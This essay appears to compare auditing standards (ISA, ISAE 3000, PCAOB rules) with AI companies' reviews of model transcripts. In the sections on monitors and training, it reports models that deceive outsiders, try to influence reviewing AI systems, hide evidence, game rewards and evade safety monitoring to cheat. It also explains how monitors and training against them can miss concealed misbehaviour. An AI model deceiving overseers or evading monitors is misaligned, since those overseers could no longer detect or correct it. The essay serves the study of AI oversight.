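The company also has to be careful if it uses the monitor's scores to choose which transcripts people read. This makes a sample more efficient for estimating a rate, but a violator's transcripts will tend to have low scores. When a model may be hiding violations, the smallest chance of selection therefore matters more than the average. If staff read 1% of all transcripts but only 0.1% of the low-scoring ones, the audit's chance of catching the violator falls from 0.9% to 0.09% per case.

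The company can use both the scan and the audit. The scan will find most of the accidents, and when the audit finds something the scan missed, the company can use that case to improve the monitor.

### Can a company deter a model?

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants above all to deter violations. If one happens anyway, the inspector wants to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

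Suppose a violator gains some amount if undetected and pays a penalty if caught. With a chance d of detection, breaking the rules doesn't pay on average if

penalty > gain × (1 − d) / d

To deter misconduct, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain if the chance of detection is 5%, and more than 110 times the gain if the chance is 0.9%. These ratios can be realistic for a person, such as a contractor who might lose their job or face prosecution over a few hours of unauthorised access. Announcing audits can then prevent some misconduct, provided that nobody can predict which transcripts the staff will read.

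The penalty for an AI model is much less clear. A company can end its run, retrain it or withdraw it, but these measures deter the model only if it takes them into account and would choose to avoid them. If a model pursues nothing beyond its current task, a live monitor that might stop the task could influence what it does, but a review the following week presumably would not, because the task would be over.

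There is some evidence that models behave differently when they believe someone is watching. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about the package incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

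Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret when a model has a reason to avoid detection. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models also behaved better in AISI's tests when Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

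If AISI's explanation is right, observation has something like a deterrent effect, but only where the model notices it. The company would then know little about how the model behaves when the model thinks nobody is looking. I would not rely on deterrence in an assurance claim about a model, since nobody has shown which consequences, if any, a model tries to avoid.

### How training can teach a model to look clean

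During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, training equally favours attempts without misbehaviour and attempts whose misbehaviour the monitor missed, because both get the same score.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 attempts involve cheating. Ninety are obvious cheats, which the monitor catches 95% of the time, and ten are subtle ones, which it catches 5% of the time. In a simplified form of training, each round discards the flagged attempts and trains the model to reproduce the mix that remains.

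| | Cheating attempts per 1,000 | Flags per 1,000 | Monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| After one round | 15 | 5 | 34% |
| After two rounds | 10 | 0.7 | 7% |

Training has cut cheating by about 90%, but flags have fallen by more than 99%. A company that still assumed a sensitivity of 86% would estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts involved cheating, when the true figure is ten in 1,000. This could happen even if the model didn't know about the monitor or intend to deceive anyone. The outcome would be worse if subtle cheating scored higher than honest work, because training would then make the subtle cheating more common.

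Real training can produce related habits. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, which lost three days of training, and changed the training environments. The notes show how a model can learn to write for whoever is grading it, though they were not concealment.

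In August, Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments to detect attempts to escape them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but did not explain how. One general precaution is to exclude at least one monitor's verdicts from the scoring, so that its sensitivity doesn't decline in the way the table shows. Even then, a company that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags may be choosing the version whose misbehavior the monitor is worst at detecting. However, choosing among a few versions exerts far less selection pressure than millions of scored attempts.

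The same problem arises if the scoring program has access to a model's chain of thought, because training may then favour reasoning that looks good over reasoning that reveals what the model is doing. Anthropic tries to prevent this but has failed more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring program during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

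The 8% measures how much reasoning the reward function had access to, not how much that exposure changed what the models wrote. The effect could be negligible if the reasoning had little influence on the scores. The exposure still matters for transcript review because many monitors depend on the chain of thought.

Training can also give a model a reason to avoid monitoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In later cybersecurity simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. A model may therefore try to avoid detection just because a monitor is keeping it from getting a high score.

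### Do current models conceal what they do?

Anthropic's September assessment of its four incidents found that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". It also found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned exercises. Rein (2026), a researcher at METR, wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the industry's recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs.

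Both conclusions rest on incidents that somebody found. Well-concealed actions are less likely to be among them, so the known cases probably understate how well models can conceal what they do. Direct tests of the monitors avoid this bias. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

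There is also evidence that models sometimes conceal what they are doing. Anthropic's September finding did not cover AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 deceived people outside the exercise. According to XenoSpectrum, the model tried to reassure them that its code was safe after someone warned that it was malicious. In five of eight other runs, it tried to influence any AI system that might review its code. The deception was aimed at outsiders, and the investigators could still reconstruct it from the records.

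In other cases, models come closer to hiding from the developer. The law firm Akerman, summarising a METR report, describes three incidents in which one company's flagship model took deliberate steps to hide evidence of misbehaviour. During these incidents, the company's interpretability tools showed internal patterns associated with avoiding detection.

A company can conclude less from finding no concealment if its models could have hidden it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this its first claim about misalignment: models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving detectable evidence. Several of the report's later arguments depend on this claim, but it lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

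Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to act several times, and that the company's monitors would then probably catch at least one attempt. This is persuasive if the monitors miss attempts at random. But if they miss the same conduct every time, repetition does little to increase the chance of detection, as in the all-or-none column of the earlier table.

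METR's October review of this part of the Risk Report offers only limited outside confirmation. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked from the report alone, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not search its transcripts for concealment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review.

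Current models seem to conceal their actions only occasionally, and often badly. A monitor's average sensitivity is therefore still a useful guide to how well it will detect most misbehaviour, but a poor guide to how well it will detect a capable model or a malicious user who is trying to hide. The gap between the two may be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A company that measured its monitor's sensitivity on one model may therefore overestimate it for the next.

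## What do auditing standards allow a reviewer to claim after testing everything?

An auditor who tests every transaction in a company's books can claim reasonable assurance about its accounts, the same level that testing samples can provide. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that most countries outside the United States use. A paper by one of its working groups, *Exploring the Growing Use of Technology in the Audit* (2016), concludes that testing 100% of a population does not raise the level of assurance or change what "reasonable assurance" means. *Data Analytics in a Financial Statements Audit* (2021), guidance from Singapore's institute of accountants (ISCA) that is also known as AGS 13, repeats the conclusion almost word for word.

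Neither document binds auditors by itself. The first was a request for comments, and the second helps auditors apply Singapore's standards. One borrows its wording from the other, so they amount to a single opinion, whose real support comes from the binding standards.

### What an auditor promises

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 200 requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The auditor needs enough suitable evidence to reduce audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong, to an acceptably low level, which ISA 200 doesn't quantify.

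Auditors often treat the risk as a product:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong before the audit starts. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work fails to reveal it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the travel company's accounts are materially wrong. If they are, there is a 10% chance that the auditor's sample will show no problem and, separately, a 5% chance that the auditor will misread the evidence. Detection risk is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, and audit risk is 20% × 14.5%, or 2.9%. Testing every payment removes the 10%, which leaves a detection risk of 5% and an audit risk of 1%. The auditor can reduce these risks further only by reading the evidence better.

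Real auditors seldom have such figures, and ISA 200 treats assessing these risks as a matter of judgement. It also explains why no audit can bring the risk to zero. Accounts contain estimates on which reasonable people can disagree, such as how many customers will never pay. Managers may withhold information or lie, and the auditor has no legal power to search the premises. The audit also has to finish in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, although cost alone doesn't justify skipping a necessary procedure that has no substitute. Software that can test every record mainly eases the limits of time and cost.

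### What counts as a sample

ISA 530 defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a population, with every item having a chance of selection. So an auditor who tests everything is not sampling. Neither is a company whose software picks the 50 most worrying transcripts for people to read, because the low-ranked ones have no chance of selection. ISA 500, the standard on evidence, calls picking transcripts this way selecting specific items, and an auditor can't project the results onto the rest of the population.

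ISA 530 defines sampling risk as the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one they would have reached by applying the same procedure to the whole population. Because this definition compares a sample with a full test, a full test has no sampling risk, even if its conclusion is wrong. Errors from other causes fall under non-sampling risk, and ISA 530's examples include using an unsuitable procedure and failing to recognise a misstatement.

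ISA 500 allows auditors to test every item. Under the standard, this may make sense when the population consists of a few large items, when it carries a serious risk that other tests can't address well, or when software can redo a repetitive calculation cheaply. Whichever method auditors choose, they must evaluate whether the company's data are reliable enough, which can mean obtaining evidence that the data are accurate and complete.

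ISCA gives the example of data fields that should never be blank. If some are blank, the company's controls may not be working, and the auditor may have to wait until the company corrects its records. A transcript that breaks off halfway through a command should raise the same doubt.

ISA 200 and ISA 530 have changed little since 2009. The IAASB proposed a revised ISA 500 in 2022 and later made that work part of a wider project on audit evidence. The existing ISA 500 still applied in 2026.

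### Why fraud is harder to find than error

According to ISA 240, auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error. People who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor, and several people may work together to make the false records agree. Managers can also override controls that work well against everyone else. ISA 240 treats this as a risk at every company and requires auditors to test journal entries, the individual postings to the accounts, even when they have no reason for suspicion.

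Auditors must also make some of their work unpredictable. They might arrive at a branch unannounced, or test an account normally too small to matter. A full test doesn't meet this requirement by itself. If the travel company's staff know that software compares every payment with an invoice, they also know that a payment with a forged invoice will pass.

A revised ISA 240 applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most auditors will first use it on accounts for 2027. The revision strengthens auditors' duties on fraud and still requires them to be unpredictable.

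### The wording of a conclusion

A review of transcripts would not fall under the ISAs, which cover financial statements. The closest standard is the IAASB's ISAE 3000, whose 2013 revision was still in force in 2026. It covers assurance about other subjects, such as whether an organisation followed a law or whether its controls worked. The reviewer can offer reasonable or limited assurance, and the level determines the form of the conclusion. For the travel company's rule about cards, the two conclusions might read as follows.

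| Level | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the company's agents complied with its card rule from January to March, in all material respects. |
| Limited assurance | Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the agents did not comply with the card rule, in all material respects. |

For a limited assurance conclusion, the reviewer still has to do enough work to give readers a meaningful level of confidence, and has to investigate further if anything suggests a material problem. The report must also summarise the work done, because that varies much more between limited assurance engagements than between reasonable assurance ones.

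Another IAASB standard, ISRS 4400, covers agreed-upon procedures, in which a practitioner carries out specified checks and reports the findings without offering assurance. The practitioner might report that a search of 1,000 transcripts for wrong-card payments produced 125 flags and that people confirmed 80 of them. Readers must draw their own conclusions about the other 875 transcripts.

Anthropic's statement that its scan of 481 million transcripts found no other comparable cases resembles limited assurance. But it is closer to a report of findings than to either kind of assurance, because Anthropic did the work itself and didn't publish its criteria for severity.

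### Should a full test earn a higher grade?

According to the 2016 IAASB paper, auditors once tested a relatively high proportion of a company's records by hand. As businesses grew too large and complex for this, auditors began assessing where the risks lay and concentrating on those areas. If the volume of transactions forced auditors to give up broad testing, we might reasonably expect software that makes it possible again to restore some confidence too.

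A full test can also reveal things that a sample would miss. *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the example of an auditor who analyses all of a company's revenue and finds a new risk in sales to one customer or location. Some auditors told the IAASB's working group that they got too little credit for such analysis, because they still had to carry out required procedures that the analysis seemed to have made redundant.

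The working group's reasons for its position were that auditors have to use judgement and that the data may be incomplete or invalid. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology*, guidance from February 2023, adds several more reasons, of varying strength, for why testing an entire population can leave misstatements undetected.

The need for judgement is a good reason not to claim certainty about a set of accounts, since data about past loans can't settle how many borrowers will default next year. It is a weaker reason when the question is narrow and factual. If the travel company wants to know whether the amounts on its stored invoices add up to the stored total, a program can check every invoice, and the answer will be close to certain.

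Incomplete data is a stronger objection, because even a perfect test of the recorded payments can't find an unrecorded one. Checking the ledger against bank statements and delivery notes reduces the problem, but would still miss a payment that left no trace anywhere. The 2023 guidance also warns that someone may have "cleansed" the data before the test by removing or changing entries that looked wrong, which could include the entries the auditor needed to see.

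A test of every item may also cover only part of what the auditor has to check. Software might match every sale to an invoice and a payment without showing that the customer existed. Auditors use the term "assertions" for the separate points they have to check, such as whether a transaction occurred, whether the amount is right and whether the records are complete. "We tested 100%" therefore means little unless the auditor adds what the test was for. This doesn't show that full testing has a limit, since the auditor could add tests for the remaining assertions.

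The software and the people using it can also make mistakes. The working group worried that auditors and the public would trust a result just because a program had produced it. Better tools and training could make such mistakes rarer. Fraud is harder to reduce, because someone who knows the test can prepare records that will pass it.

Even with a perfect tool, missing records, deception and disputed judgements would remain. But the rule is partly about labels, because the standards have no named level between reasonable and absolute assurance. An auditor whose full test cut audit risk from 2.9% to 1% would gain real confidence but sign the same form of opinion. According to the 2023 guidance, automated tools can make evidence more persuasive.

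### What to do with thousands of exceptions

A full test often produces more discrepancies than anyone can investigate. Under the 2023 IAASB guidance, auditors should decide beforehand what they expect the population to look like. Suppose an auditor compares a million card payments with a travel company's bookings and expects a few hundred mismatches, but finds 9,000. The test may be badly designed, or the auditor may have misunderstood the business, so the auditor looks for the cause before treating every mismatch as a likely error.

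In this example, 8,200 of the mismatches date from June, when the company changed booking systems and lost some reference numbers. The auditor can separate June and test it another way. Of the other 800, 700 differ by less than a pound because of currency conversion, and 100 are payments with no booking. The guidance calls items like these exceptions, meaning they may indicate a misstatement or a failed control and need further investigation. Because the 700 are alike, the auditor can test a representative sample of them. The 100 could have many causes, so it is safer to check them all.

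Anthropic's staff likewise read only a sample of the flagged transcripts from contractors' red-teaming exercises. The guidance would support this only if those transcripts were alike in the relevant respects, and they weren't if a contractor was using the job as cover.

The guidance also bars auditors from adjusting a test after seeing the results in order to reduce the workload, get the same number of exceptions as last year, or hide the effects of poor data. If there isn't enough time to investigate, the auditor has to change the plan and find more time. By that standard, an AI company shouldn't set its monitor's threshold by the number of flags its staff can read. The company may have no better way to decide which cases to pursue first, but it then can't treat the transcripts below the threshold as cleared.

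If an item passes the test, that result doesn't require the auditor to investigate it individually. But the auditor still needs enough evidence about the whole population, including the items that passed, and may have to get it from other procedures. In a transcript review, this would mean reading some unflagged transcripts or planting known cases.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its rules already covered how to plan and evaluate a sample, but not how to handle the items flagged by a test of the whole population. In June 2024 the board adopted amendments to cover this, and the SEC approved them that August. According to the SEC notice, they take effect for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first apply to the 2026 accounts.

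The amendments set out what auditors must consider when they investigate the items such a test identifies. An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes must achieve each of them. For example, if software scans all revenue to find risky areas, the auditor can also count the scan as proof that the revenue is correct only if the scan was precise enough for that purpose. The same limit would apply if someone cited Anthropic's wide scan for internet access as evidence that no model had sabotaged internal code.

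The PCAOB also requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of information that a company received from an outside source and gave to them in electronic form, such as a bank's payment data. The board's investor advisers had worried that auditors relied too much on what companies gave them. The amendments don't cover specific questions about the use of AI in audits, so even in accounting they don't settle how an auditor should test an AI reviewer.

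### Applying the rules to a review of transcripts

An assurance engagement starts with criteria. Under ISAE 3000, these have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers need access to them. Criteria are reliable if different reviewers would reach reasonably consistent answers when using them. "Any payment with a card the customer did not choose" is nearly reliable, although the company would have to say whether a payment counts if the customer agrees to switch cards. "Severe misalignment" is not reliable unless the company publishes a scale with examples. The company also has to set the criteria before it sees the results, or it could define severity to exclude whatever it found.

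The reviewer then needs evidence that the population is complete. An auditor wouldn't accept a company's list of payments without checking it, and a reviewer should likewise check an AI company's list of transcripts against billing records and network logs. Anthropic's July scan would probably have failed this test.

The tool needs testing as well. ISCA tells audit firms to determine that a data analytics tool receives complete and appropriate inputs, works as designed and produces output that suits its purpose. Firms must also consider the general computer controls that keep the tool working and the training of the people who use it. For a monitor, checking that it works as designed would include measuring what share of each kind of misbehaviour in the criteria the whole process catches, from the first flag to the human reader.

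Under ISA 500, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. Managers' answers to an auditor's questions are useful, but they aren't normally enough on their own to show that there is no material misstatement. A model's chain of thought resembles a manager's answer in this respect. An auditor would say that when Anthropic relied on Claude's stated reasoning in July, it did the equivalent of accepting management's answers without other evidence.

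Finally, the reviewer has to be independent. The international ethics code for accountants requires an unbiased state of mind and no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt it. Such ties include holding shares in the client and reviewing one's own work. An AI company that scans its own transcripts with its own model has a financial interest in the result and is reviewing its own work. The scan can still be honest and useful, as internal audit work often is, but neither is independent assurance. Outside auditors have to evaluate internal audit work before relying on it.

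### Where the comparison breaks down

Accountants measure the size of a mistake in money. ISA 320, the standard on materiality, gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example starting point for a profit-making company. If the travel company made a pre-tax profit of £2 million, its auditor might treat errors totalling £100,000 as material. The auditor would then work to a lower figure, called performance materiality, of perhaps £70,000 to leave room for undetected errors. The 2023 IAASB guidance confirms that auditors still need this lower figure when they test everything. Software set to find only single errors of more than £100,000 would miss 200 errors of £1,000 each, which total twice that amount.

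Nobody has agreed on a similar scale for AI misbehaviour. A reviewer can't add twenty false visa applications to one break-in, and a company can't offset either with a year of good conduct. ISAE 3000 lets reviewers judge materiality by the nature of a failure as well as its size, so a transcript reviewer could assess failures without combining them into a single number. Someone would still have to decide which incidents mattered, and the company, its customers and the victims might disagree.

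Accounts also have built-in checks. In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each transaction at least twice, for instance as money leaving the bank account and as an expense, and the two sides must be equal. A company can get around this check by leaving out both entries, but the supplier and the bank keep their own records of the payment, and it is much harder to make the bank's records agree with the omission. By contrast, a transcript may be the only detailed record of what an agent did.

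The third difference is that an AI reviewer may resemble the model whose work it reads. Human auditors have a milder version of this problem, since many finance directors trained at the same firms and learned the same habits. Opus 4.8 reviewing the work of another Claude model is more like a near-copy of the finance director checking the company's books. Auditing standards have rules about shares, fees and family ties, but none about how similarly the auditor and the client think.

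### Who checks the companies' reviews?

Outside checks of Anthropic's work have expanded quickly since August 2026. METR agreed to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended by the two organizations. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. A reviewer who saw only the four known cases could assess Anthropic's account of them but could not look for a fifth. METR does not appear to have published the results yet.

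On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement, in which a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Among other things, Anthropic requires its evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

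EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people from METR company equipment and workspace, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An auditor would agree, since a second reviewer should be able to follow the first one's steps.

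METR's early work with AI companies was very different from this. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's description of it as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", for which companies provided some private access and computing credits. METR was already calling for formal arrangements with firm commitments on access.

METR's recent reports differ in how much it saw and how much it could publish. It reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October under the older terms, which gave Anthropic a right of veto. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the review before the new arrangement and expected different terms for future work.

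On 5 November, METR published a much deeper study, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Refusing payment is in one respect stricter than financial auditing, where the client normally pays the auditor's fee. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit, while METR needs Anthropic to keep granting it access.

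For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

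If a client keeps evidence from an auditor, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Here METR saw the evidence, but its readers did not. Auditors' working papers are confidential too, so secrecy alone doesn't make METR's conclusions worse than an audit opinion. But readers of an audit opinion have two protections that METR's readers lack. They know which standards the auditor had to follow, and in many countries a regulator inspects the auditor's files.

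There is some evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR later published an updated review anticipating changes to the report. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

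None of these reports certifies a scan of transcripts. They assess Anthropic's arguments about risk or the speed of its research, so they don't show that the 481 million transcripts were the right ones or that Claude judged them correctly. Some of METR's other work comes closer to what auditors call a test of controls, which checks whether a company's safeguards work instead of checking individual transactions. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. Such an exercise can reveal particular weaknesses in a monitor, but it doesn't measure how many past cases the monitor missed.

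Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent researchers could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good.

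Cotra's objection applies more to claims about overall risk than to a scan of transcripts. An outsider could check whether a stated list was complete, or whether a monitor caught 285 of 300 planted cases, without first settling how dangerous the models are. But the published evidence may be incomplete. Cotra notes that the Hugging Face report included a methods appendix but left out the prompts and code. In an AI review of transcripts, the prompts contain the monitor's instructions, so without them an outside reader can't tell exactly what the monitor was told to look for.
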